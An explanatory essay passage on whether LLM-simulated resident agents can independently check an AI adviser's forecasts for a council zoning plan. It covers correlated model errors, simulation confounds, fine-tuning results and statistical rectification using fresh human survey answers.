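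*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* lists the same tendency as its fifth distortion and calls it "hyper-rationality". Its agents used a base model from a different company and represented different people. When an error appears in two base models and persists even when agents are given detailed personal histories, an AI adviser is likely to make it too, although neither study tested an adviser.

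In the zoning case, the station plan produces homes only if owners near stations sell or build. Suppose developers offer 30% above the market price, and the adviser predicts that one in five owners will accept within ten years. The staff have agents for 100 of these owners, and 20 of the agents accept. But the real owners may like their gardens, dread moving or want to stay near a grandchild, and only four of the 100 may sell. The adviser and the agents would then both have overestimated how much money matters to the owners, and the council would get a fifth of the homes it expected.

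These agents might also have given generous answers in a survey. In the 19 studies described earlier, agents expressed more public-spirited attitudes than the people they represented. The council's agents could therefore overstate both residents' goodwill towards new housing and their willingness to sell at a profit.

As one remedy, Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people have actually done. A city already has some, such as building permits and property sales. If owners near the last new station turned down similar offers, that is better evidence about the station plan than the agents' predictions.

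### When changing one fact changes others

Simulated experiments have a different problem, even if the agents represent people well. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) give the example of a shop that wants to know how many fewer people would buy a drink at a higher price. In a real experiment, the shop raises the price for randomly chosen customers, and nothing else about the drink or the shop changes. In a simulation, the experimenter changes the price in the prompt.

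In ordinary text, a high price comes with other differences. The drink may be better, the shop may be in an airport, or rival drinks may be expensive too. A good predictor of text takes these into account, so the simulated customer who sees a high price is also in a different situation. The experimenter wanted the first part of this sum but gets both:

simulated effect = effect of the stated change + effect of other changes the model infers

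Simulated demand may then fall too little as the price goes up, or even rise. Adding agents does not help, because they are all given the same prompt and make similar inferences from it. Gui and Toubia argue that better training data cannot fully solve the problem, because the prompt is ambiguous about everything it leaves out.

The experimenter could state the other facts, such as the price of rival drinks. But that makes them unnaturally prominent, so an agent may give great weight to a price that a real customer would hardly notice. Gui and Toubia found it more promising to tell the model about the experiment, for example that the shop is setting the price at random. Researchers usually avoid telling human participants this much because it can change their behavior.

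The rent scenario in *HugAgent* shows how the difficulty could affect zoning. It tells every participant that their monthly rent has fallen, but at least one of them owned their home. An agent playing that owner has to ignore the statement, imagine that the owner now rents, or treat it as news about the neighbourhood. Each reading could lead to a different rating. A lower rent might also suggest that the city is losing jobs, although the scenario makes this reading less likely by linking the lower rent to the new apartments.

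The model may also infer different settings for the council's two plans. Text about six-storey buildings near stations tends to describe large cities, big developers and young renters, while text about four homes on a lot more often describes suburbs and small builders. If the model fills in these details, the agents will be comparing two different cities, and some of the difference in support will come from the added details rather than the plans.

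Interviews limit how much the simulated resident changes when the plan changes, because both prompts contain the same facts about the resident. The model cannot easily turn a homeowner who drives to work into a young renter. But an interview does not specify who would build the flats, how long construction would take or what would happen to rents, and residents' reactions may depend on all three.

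The staff could give the same description of the city, builders and timetable with both plans, and explain that the council is considering both for the same streets. They could also ask some agents and a few residents what they expect to happen to traffic and rents under each plan. Residents will make guesses too, so the agents' guesses are a problem only where they differ from the residents'. If the agents expect luxury flats near the station and residents expect affordable ones, the agents are rating a different plan from the one residents have in mind. If the adviser also assumed luxury flats, the agents' ratings could support its forecast only because they share that assumption.

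## Whether another base model or further training makes the agents independent

If the adviser and the agents both assume that the flats near the station will be luxury ones, an obvious remedy is to run them on different models. The planning staff could use a base model from another company, or one trained further on records of what people say and do. Polling gives some reason to think this could help. The poll aggregator 50+1 explains that averaging election polls reduces error because different pollsters don't fully share their mistakes. But it doesn't collect simulated polls, since their errors lack this structure.

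### Why models from different companies make the same mistakes

Companies train their models separately but largely on the same public web pages, so any imbalance between columnists and residents on those pages affects all the models. Later training makes the models more alike because it uses people's ratings of their answers, and raters at different companies probably like many of the same things, such as a polite and public-spirited tone.

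Models also learn from each other's output. Developers sometimes train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and the web pages that new models train on contain more and more AI-written text. Either way, an error about homeowners can spread from one company's model to another's.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only 33% of the time. The measure leaves out questions that either model got right, so two models don't look similar just because both are accurate.

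The overlap was larger for models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, so using models from different developers should help somewhat. But the overlap was also substantially larger for more accurate models, and a council would probably want a leading model for both the adviser and the agents.

Goel and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. Their measure of similarity also counts agreement on correct answers and uses the probabilities that models give to each option.

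Some of this overlap may be harmless. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* counts all wrong answers as equally wrong, but some are nearly right, and accurate models may agree because they choose those. Exam questions also differ from questions about what residents will think.

Work from 2026 on forecasts and opinions is closer to the council's problem, and it also finds a lot of overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, for example, reports a correlation of 0.77 between forecasting errors.

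Morris and colleagues combined GPT and Claude, which barely changed the error. This result gives another estimate of how correlated the two models' errors are. If two simulations have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by √((1 + r)/2). Averaging would reduce the typical error by 29% if the errors were independent (r = 0), and even a 5% reduction would imply a correlation of about 0.8.

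There is also evidence that models make different errors. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, had three leading models answer as members of groups defined by traits such as age, education and income, then compared their answers with ten high-quality US and Canadian surveys. The models sometimes misrepresented the same group differently on the same question. If one model overstates older renters' support for the station plan and another understates it, comparing their answers would alert the staff to a problem.

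But the models in Ratto's study were less accurate for disadvantaged groups, including people with less education or lower incomes. So the council could see two models disagree about such residents when neither is accurate about them. The study used demographic agents, so it can't show whether interviews would remove the differences between models or leave only the errors they share.

### What a new base model did to anchored agents

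Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) point out that earlier studies of simulated opinion relied on a single model, usually the latest GPT. Studies that compare several models mostly report each model's accuracy. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes an early Verasight study in which different models missed the real figures for Donald Trump's approval and the vote for Congress by 4 to 23 percentage points. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, so a more accurate model can still be wrong in the same direction as the others.

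*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reran its 19 studies with GPT-5, a DeepSeek model and two Gemini models. None did significantly better than GPT-4.1. Zhang and Ma's six other models also had similar accuracies. These results suggest that replacing the base model wouldn't reduce a council's accuracy much, but they don't show whether the new model would make different mistakes.

Park and colleagues ran all their agents first on GPT-4o and later on Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the share of General Social Survey answers that the agents matched with each model.

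| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

Agents scored about four points higher with Claude Opus 5.5 than with GPT-4o, whatever information about the person the prompt contained. The combined agents gained only 0.2 points more than the demographic agents, a difference that could be chance. So the newer model was not much better at using what a person had said. Its advantage was general, and an adviser running on the same model would have it too. The researchers also changed the prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. GPT-4o first wrote notes on each person in the role of various social scientists and then reasoned step by step, while Claude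 Opus 5.5 received only the person's material and the questions.

Part of the gain came from more consistent answers. When the researchers ran the same interview agents twice, the agents repeated their answers 79% of the time with GPT-4o and 96% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5. After a statistical correction for this randomness, there was no detectable difference in how well the two models told people apart on the survey. Random variation between runs largely cancels out when the staff add up 1,000 agents, so more consistent answers would make each agent more accurate but wouldn't improve the city-wide total much.

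Personal information improved the averages more with the newer model. Interviews and survey answers together removed 50% of the demographic agents' average error with Claude Opus 5.5 and 30% with GPT-4o. A good choice of base model may therefore help interviews reduce the error the agents share, even if it doesn't help them predict individuals.

Changing the model also moved some errors from one group of people to another. GPT-4o's demographic agents matched 63% of extremely liberal participants' answers but 49% of conservatives', a gap of 14 points. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points. For the combined agents, the gap fell from 7.1 to 5.2 points.

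Other errors may have persisted across base models. GPT-4o's interview agents also ranked the effect in the blame experiment fourth of five instead of second, but the real effects were too close together for this to be strong evidence of a shared mistake.

Comparing the models on single questions would show more. One question asks people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how rich or poor Black people are as a group. Interview agents built on GPT-4o matched 15% of participants' answers, about the rate expected from random choice, although participants repeated their own answers roughly half the time. If agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 failed on this question in the same way, the two companies' models would probably share an assumption that interviews don't correct. Park and colleagues let academic researchers apply for access to every agent's answers, so a researcher could calculate each model's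 average error on each question and correlate the two sets of errors.

A council that knew how closely each simulation's errors matched the adviser's might sensibly choose the less accurate model. Suppose the adviser's typical error is 0.16 standard deviations and it overestimates support for the station plan by 0.3. An equally accurate simulation whose errors have a 0.9 correlation with the adviser's will on average be too high by 0.27. The expected gap between the two forecasts is then only 0.03, well within the usual scatter of 0.07. A less accurate simulation, with a typical error of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.5, will on average be too high by 0.19, so the expected gap is 0.11, with a scatter of 0.17. Neither check is reliable on a single question, but the adviser's error is easier to detect with the less accurate simulation, because the expected gap is larger relative to the scatter.

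### Training on human answers

Developers can also fine-tune a language model, which means training it further, on what real people said or chose. Park and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights are public. They trained it on four-fifths of their participants, giving it each person's interview and survey answers along with the answers it had to predict, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until every participant had been in the test group once.

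The last column of the table shows how much of the demographic agents' distortion each method removed. The figure is the median share across eight ways in which simulated answers differ from people's as a group, such as wrong averages and too little variety.

| Model and information about the person | Trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | Survey accuracy | Distortion removed |
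|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, demographic facts | Yes | 62.2% | 28% |
| Qwen, interview and survey answers | No | 69.0% | — |
| Qwen, interview and survey answers | Yes | 75.2% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | No | 72.8% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning made a smaller model better than Claude Opus 5.5, but only when the model also had people's own accounts. When it had only demographic facts, it mostly learned to give everyone the typical answer.

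Part of the gain is probably a reduction in the errors the agents share with the adviser. If the model's training text has led it to overestimate support for some policy, hundreds of real answers about that policy will correct that estimate, and the adviser doesn't have those answers. But the correction applies only to the questions people answered, so people would also have to answer questions about the station plan.

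The fine-tuned agents' averages missed the participants' by 0.11 standard deviations. The model learned each survey question from the answers of roughly 840 people, and the plain average of answers from 840 randomly chosen people would typically miss by only 0.03 standard deviations. A council that had such answers would hardly need the simulation to estimate total support.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports on fine-tuning without the target questions. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the *Twin-2K-500* participants' answers to the original 500 questions, hoping it would learn how one person's answers relate to each other. On the 19 new studies, the fine-tuned model was not significantly better than ordinary GPT-4.1. It was also worse at following instructions, and the team had to rewrite the prompts to get answers in a consistent format.

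The team also tried Centaur, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur was more accurate than the original Llama on the new studies but less accurate than GPT-4.1. This was a hard test for Centaur, because it had been trained to answer one question at a time and had not been trained to use a description of a particular person. Broader training data might work better. So far, though, training on human behaviour has helped much more on questions that people had already answered than on new ones. Centaur and the fine-tuned Qwen also began as ordinary language models, so their answers may still reflect many of the beliefs in the text they were first trained on.

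Park and colleagues' fine-tuning did not fix the agents' errors in the economic games, even though the model had trained on other participants' choices in the same games. Participants sent 68% of their money in the trust game and put 74% into the shared pool in the public goods game. The combined agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 gave less than participants did, at 52% and 56% respectively. The fine-tuned Qwen agents gave more, at 90% in both games, and nearly all of them gave the same answer.

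If the adviser overestimated how much people care about money and the agents underestimated it, the disagreement would be easy to notice. For example, if the adviser predicted that 20 of 100 owners near the station would sell and the agents predicted that none would, the staff would know that at least one forecast was badly wrong. They would still have to find out from the owners which.

### A method with no language model

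The conventional statistical model that matched Park and colleagues' combined agents, with an accuracy of 72.6%, was a set of decision trees trained without the interviews. Each tree sorts people by their answers to other questions, such as whether they attend church every week, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors.

This method does not depend on the adviser's training text. Its mistakes come from the limits of the survey and the particular people who answered it, so there is little reason to expect them to match the adviser's. A council could therefore use it as an independent check about as accurate as the best prompted agents, if enough people have answered the question. The trees were 66.9% accurate when trained on 100 people's answers and 69.8% when trained on 200.

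The trees can't predict answers to a question that nobody has answered, because they don't take the question's text as input. A language model can answer questions about the station plan only because it learned from text what flats, stations and homeowners are like. The adviser learned much the same things from similar text, so the knowledge that makes the agents useful for new proposals also makes their errors likely to overlap with the adviser's.

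Interviews did not help the trees either. When the researchers converted each transcript into a list of numbers and gave the trees only those numbers, accuracy was 61.6%, about the same as with demographic facts. Agents given the same transcripts scored 7.8 points higher. A language model can interpret what a person says, but it also brings general beliefs about people, and no one has yet found a way to keep that ability without those beliefs.

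### Errors that come from guessing

Some of the agents' shared error may come from predicting each resident's most likely answer, rather than from training text. Suppose that 60% of residents support the station plan and that nothing in their interviews separates supporters from opponents. The best guess for every resident is then "support", so the simulation shows 100% support. This could happen even if the base model's information about the city were perfectly accurate.

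Two of Park and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. The trees had no text that could skew their answers, yet the overall spread of those answers differed from people's by 0.14 steps along the answer scale, almost as much as the combined agents' did (0.16). The fine-tuned Qwen agents with only demographic facts were trained on hundreds of correct answers to each question, but their averages were still off by 0.28 standard deviations, hardly better than the ordinary demographic agents' 0.31.

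An adviser that forecasts a percentage directly would not make this mistake, so the error the agents share may be less closely related to the adviser's than its size suggests. But the same reasoning makes the benefit of interviews harder to interpret. Interviews may have improved the averages partly by improving guesses about individuals, so that fewer people were wrongly counted with the majority. The base model's assumptions about how homeowners react to flats may not have changed.

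The staff could avoid much of the problem by asking each agent how likely its resident is to support the plan, then averaging the probabilities. When Park and colleagues asked for probabilities for 200 participants, the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. Averaging them should make the simulated total more accurate. It could also raise the correlation between the total's error and the adviser's, because more of the remaining error would come from beliefs that the two models share.

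### AI in the interviews

All these remedies assume that the residents' accounts are their own. In the interview study, however, a language model wrote the follow-up questions. Park and colleagues report an average of 82 follow-ups per interview, alongside 99 scripted questions, so the model wrote about 45% of the questions.

The participants' answers were still their own, but the model influenced which parts of their lives they described. If a resident says that she moved house after a block of flats went up next door, an interviewer that assumes people care mainly about money may ask what she sold the house for and never ask whether she missed the light in her kitchen. Her agent will then have a true but one-sided account, which could be the one the adviser already expected.

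The available evidence suggests that using an AI interviewer instead of a person has little effect on the agents' accuracy. In pilot tests, agents built from 25 interviews by the AI and agents built from 10 interviews by people predicted survey answers equally well. With so few interviews, the tests could have missed a moderate difference. They also did not measure whether the AI's questions made the agents' errors more like another model's.

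An easy test would be to rebuild the agents using only the answers to scripted questions and see whether their errors become less similar to an adviser's. The council could also write its own follow-up questions about housing, with help from people who oppose the plan.

### Chatbots answering surveys

A respondent who pastes survey questions into a chatbot would do more damage, because the answers themselves would come from a language model. Suppose real residents rate the station plan 3.4 out of 6 and a chatbot rates it 4.5. The average rises only to about 3.46 if 5% of the responses come from the chatbot, but to 3.73 if 30% do. The agents would also look better in tests, because the staff would partly be comparing one model's answers with another's.

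Pew Research Center warns that people are using AI to fake survey responses at scale. It says the threat applies to opt-in surveys, which anyone can join online, but not to its own panel, whose members it selects from a list of US home addresses. Both main projects on anchored agents recruited from opt-in panels.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots did not dominate either project's data. Park and colleagues held their interviews by voice in the summer of 2024, and speaking a chatbot's answers aloud for two hours would have taken some effort. In the 19 studies of *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the agents were much more accurate than people on factual questions, such as those about fees and surcharges. If most participants had been using chatbots, they would probably have known the answers too. In one of the studies, only 0.4% of 1,003 participants admitted to looking up any of the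 news headlines they were asked about. This figure is weak evidence, since people might not admit it and looking up headlines is not the same as using a chatbot.

None of this shows how often respondents use chatbots, and screening respondents can make a poll less accurate. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways to remove people who make no effort to answer truthfully. One of them, matching respondents to voter records, increased the error because it also removed genuine respondents. The council could instead invite residents by post from a list of addresses and interview some of them in person. This would be slower, but it would give the staff much better grounds for believing that the answers came from residents.

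## The case for using such agents only alongside fresh human answers

With a list of addresses, the staff could also ask some residents directly about the station plan. Researchers who favour rectification think this step is essential, however good the interviews are.

### How rectification works

Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has chosen one of the two plans. The staff pick 100 of the 1,000 residents at random and ask them the same question. Of these residents, 51 prefer the station plan, but 63 of their agents chose it. Of the other 900 agents, 557 (62%) chose it. The agents' support for the station plan was 12 points too high among the 100 residents sampled, so the staff subtract that from 62% and get a corrected estimate of 50%.

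The subtraction removes the error the agents share on this question, whatever its cause. If the base model overestimates support for building near stations, it does so for the 100 agents as well as the 900. The remaining error depends on which 100 residents the staff happened to pick, which has nothing to do with the adviser's training text. The corrected estimate is therefore an independent check on the adviser, even if the agents alone are not.

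But the independence comes from the residents, so the staff could have ignored the agents and reported that 51% of residents prefer the station plan. The agents are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. Suppose 40 of the 100 residents disagreed with their agents, with 26 agents wrongly choosing the station plan and 14 wrongly choosing the fourplex plan. The corrected estimate would then have a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 6.4 points, compared with 5.0 points for the residents' answers alone. The agents would make the estimate less precise, because subtracting their answers adds their errors about individual residents to the calculation.

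Statisticians avoid this by giving the agents less weight:

corrected average = λ × (average of N agents) + average of (resident's answer − λ × own agent's answer) over n residents

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. At 1, this is the full correction above, and at 0 it is an ordinary survey. Any fixed weight removes the common error, because the formula adds λ times that error in the first term and subtracts it again in the second. The weight does affect the variance:

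variance = λ² × var(agents)/N + var(resident − λ × agent)/n

In the zoning example, the best weight is about 0.2. This gives a corrected estimate of 51%, with a standard error of 4.9 points, slightly smaller than the 5.0 points from the residents alone. If the adviser had forecast 62%, the staff would have had good reason to doubt it, but almost as good a reason without the agents.

The 100 residents must also be a random sample of the people whose average the council wants to know. Correcting the agents of 1,000 interviewed residents gives a good estimate for those 1,000, but if keen gardeners were more likely to agree to an interview, the estimate for the city will still be wrong.

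### How many extra people the agents are worth

With a very large number of agents, the first term of the variance disappears. The best weight is then r × sd(residents)/sd(agents), where r is the correlation between residents' answers and their agents' answers to the question. At that weight, the variance is (1 − r²) × var(residents)/n, so n people with agents give as precise an estimate as

n/(1 − r²)

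people without them.

| Correlation between agents and people | What 1,000 people are worth | Where a correlation of about this size occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1,001 | Median of 12 experiments in *Twin-2K-500* |
| 0.20 | 1,042 | Average of the 19 new studies |
| 0.26 | 1,072 | Best of the 12 experiments |
| 0.60 | 1,562 | Ordered questions on the General Social Survey |

The zoning example has a correlation of 0.20. Even the best possible agents could not predict answers perfectly, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed questions that the *Twin-2K-500* participants had answered on two occasions. About 61% of the variation between people on a question was stable, and the rest changed between occasions. An agent that predicted all of the stable part would make answers from 1,000 people as informative as answers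 from about 2,580 people without agents.

The formula doesn't include the agents' average error, so agents that overestimate everyone's support by the same amount are as useful for rectification as agents with no bias, provided they put people in the right order. Two of the experiments that Wang and colleagues examined show that agents can estimate an average effect well without predicting how individuals differ, and the reverse. In one, on how the wording of a choice affects people's decisions, the agents came close to the real effect (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for people), but their correlation with individuals was 0.003, so they would add almost nothing. In another, on whether proportions influence people more than absolute numbers, the agents' effect went in the wrong direction, yet they had the highest correlation of all, 0.26.

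Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents could make up the shortfall in a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it needed. This requires a correlation above √0.1, or about 0.32. None of the 12 experiments reached that, and the agents failed in all 500 random trials of each experiment. The researchers then tried an easier subject, how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where each person's party is obviously relevant. The best of six models still had an average correlation of only 0.22.

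### A test with 100 human answers

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested rectification on three questions for which they already had everyone's answers. The first was to estimate average energy intake from a US health survey in which about 8,500 people listed what they had eaten in the past day. The other two came from Pew's panel and had between 640 and 700 respondents each. In one, people compared their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and in the other they rated how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions.

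The team used small language models to simulate the answers in four ways. One method prompted the model with demographic facts, and a second with a portrait of the person that another model had written from their past answers. The other two fine-tuned the model, one on earlier answers from the same survey and one on a separate collection of polls. The researchers then corrected each simulation with the answers of 100 people. The table gives errors as percentages of the true average.

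| How the model simulated people | Average error before correction | Average error after correction | What the 100 people were worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56% | 4.3% | 104 |
| Portrait from past answers | 51% | 5.4% | 107 |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | 102 |
| Fine-tuned on other polls | 86% | 3.5% | 101 |

(The paper's abstract gives the uncorrected errors as 24% to 86%, but the 24% is for a baseline that used no language model.)

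The 100 people's answers account for nearly all of the fall in error from 86% to 3.5%. If combining them with the simulated answers was at most as accurate as averaging 107 people's answers, a plain average of the 100 would typically have missed by only about 3% more than the corrected estimate did, so an error of 3.5% would have become about 3.6%. The best weights for the simulated answers were also small, averaging 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. When the researchers gave the simulated answers full weight, the corrected estimate was only as accurate as a plain average of 57 to 68 people's answers.

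The portraits helped most on the diet question, where they made answers from 100 people as informative as answers from 114. The team also tried a *Twin-2K-500* question about how much money people would want to join a risky vaccine trial, but the gain was less than 2% with every method.

The same human answers can't safely be used both to train the model and to correct it. Given 1,000 answers to the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. This suggests that a council would be unwise to spend its whole survey budget on training better agents.

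Correcting the overall estimate can make the estimates for some groups less accurate. On the diet question, the correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups the team examined but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A council could get the city-wide figure right and still misjudge the neighbourhood next to the station, unless it surveyed enough people there to correct its figure separately.

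### Mixing people and predictions in experiments

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply the same idea to experiments. They treat people's answers as the standard and use the model's predictions only to make the estimated treatment effect more precise. Researchers first run a small pilot to measure how closely the predictions correlate with people's answers, then calculate the cheapest mix of the two that can detect the effect they are looking for.

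In the main example in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas and 100,000 predicted ones were together worth at most 11,275 human decisions. That implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions.

*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), which describes software for planning such studies, gives a more optimistic example. A human answer costs $5, a prediction costs one cent and the budget is $5,000. The package recommends 970 people and predictions for another 7,500 simulated participants, which is as precise as surveying about 1,900 people without predictions. But the data are invented, and the predictions correlate with the answers at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. If the correlation were 0.20, the best split of the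 same budget would be only as precise as surveying about 1,025 people when estimating a single average.

Anchored agents also cost far more than a cent, because someone has to interview each person first. The *Twin-2K-500* participants earned $37 each, so at that rate 1,000 agents would cost $37,000 before answering any questions. Suppose the council then surveys 100 of those residents about each new proposal, at $5 an answer. At a correlation of 0.20, the agents would save the council a little under $20 per survey and recover the interview cost after about 2,000 surveys. At 0.60, they would save about $240 per survey and recover it after about 150.

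### Whether to bother with the agents

Hullman and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. Once researchers have asked enough people to estimate the agents' error, those people's answers may be all they need. In the zoning case, the 100 residents' answers are more informative than those of the best prompted agents in the interview study, whose uncorrected answers were worth those of at most about 39 people. Hullman and colleagues think combining agents with human answers makes most sense where precision is valuable and people are expensive to study, as with some health interventions.

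Skipping the correction because the agents seem accurate would be riskier. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When researchers used its labels in a statistical analysis, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, because the model's mistakes were related to what the researchers were studying.

The council also can't reuse an old correction, because the agents' error differs from question to question. Knowing that they were 12 points too favourable to the station plan would be little help in estimating their error on a parking scheme. In Krsteski and colleagues' study, the portraits' errors were 82% on diet, 50% on living standards and 20% on the Supreme Court.

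A correction based on one group of people may also not work for another. For the questions about the two parties, Wang and colleagues used answers from the original study's participants to correct simulated answers for a different sample. With 500 people's answers, five of the six models came within 7 points of the original result. The sixth stayed about 29 points away however many answers the researchers used. Nobody had asked the second sample these questions, so even the five close results may not be accurate for the people in it.

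Needing fresh answers to every question also removes much of a simulation's speed advantage. One compromise is to use the agents to screen many proposals and ask residents only about the best. The staff might have the agents rate 40 versions of the station plan, then survey residents about the top two.

This would save money, but residents would never see a plan that the adviser and the agents had both wrongly rejected. Hullman and colleagues also warn that screening works worst when options differ only slightly. In one set of simulated social situations they describe, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. The staff could reduce the danger by adding a few randomly chosen rejected plans to the survey. If residents liked those as much as the top two, the screening would not be working.

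### What residents can't tell the council

Rectification brings the agents' answers closer to what people say when asked. Residents know whether they like the station plan, and most can say whether they would speak at a hearing next month. But they don't know how many homes the plan would produce in ten years or what would happen to rents, so even a perfectly corrected simulation of their answers wouldn't provide that information.

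People can also be wrong about their own behaviour. Before the day-care centres introduced their fines, parents might well have said that a fine would make them arrive on time. If agents had predicted the same, comparing them with the parents' answers would have revealed no error, and an adviser that had learned from similar statements would have agreed with both. All three would have been wrong. The agents and the adviser can share people's mistaken ideas about themselves because those ideas are in the training text too.

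Questions like these need fresh evidence about what people do. The council could first rezone the land around one station, chosen at random from several suitable ones, and record how many owners sell or build. A single station would give only a rough answer, and it would take years, but the owners' decisions would not depend on what a language model had learned about them.

### A direct test of shared error

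Fresh human answers could also show whether personal histories make agents' errors independent of an adviser's or only smaller. Using many questions that people have already answered, researchers would ask the adviser to forecast people's average answer to each, without role-playing anyone, and would calculate the simulated population's average answer. They would then subtract the real average from both to get two errors per question, and correlate the two errors across questions.

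They would do this for generic, demographic and anchored agents. A lower correlation for anchored agents than for generic ones would mean that personal histories had made the errors more independent, not just smaller. Repeating the test with other base models would show how much of the correlation comes from running the adviser and the agents on the same model.

The data for most of this are already public. The release from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* contains people's and agents' answers for the 164 outcomes in its 19 studies. Ahn and colleagues count 23 versions of the agents in it, including generic, demographic and full-history agents, and versions that run on GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models. The adviser's forecasts still have to be collected, which would take only 164 short requests per model, but the researchers would have to use models whose training ended before the results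 became public.

A few details could distort the result:

- The real average is part of both errors, so if the sample of people is unusual by chance, both errors shift together and look correlated. With an average of about 700 people per study, this effect should be small. Researchers could remove it by using half of the people to calculate the adviser's error and the other half to calculate the agents'.
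- Some scales run from "agree" to "disagree" and others the opposite way. Reversing a scale changes the sign of both errors, which can change an ordinary correlation. Measuring the errors from zero, instead of from their own averages, avoids this.
- Outcomes from the same study resemble one another, so 164 outcomes contain less information than 164 unrelated questions. With 164 unrelated questions, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about 0.61 to 0.77. If each study counted as only one question, the interval would run from about 0.36 to 0.88.

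The researchers should also report how accurate the adviser is. Earlier work that Ahn and colleagues cite found that language models are more accurate at describing the distribution of people's answers than at simulating those answers. If so, the adviser's direct forecasts may be more accurate than those of agents running on the same model, and the council would be checking the adviser's forecasts against less accurate ones.

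The 19-study data can't show the effect of interviews, because those agents have only survey histories. The interview study's data could, but an adviser may predict General Social Survey answers so well from the published results that its errors are too small to be informative. The best test would combine interviews with new questions. A council that had already interviewed 1,000 residents could record the adviser's forecasts and the agents' answers on several dozen local proposals, then ask the residents about the same proposals.

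Ahn and colleagues' analysis comes close to the direct test. Across 133 of the outcomes, the full-history agents' average answers correlated at 0.77 with people's and typically differed from them by 8.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured how well agents match people, not whether an adviser makes the same errors, so the next step would be to compare those 133 gaps with the gaps between an adviser's answers and people's.
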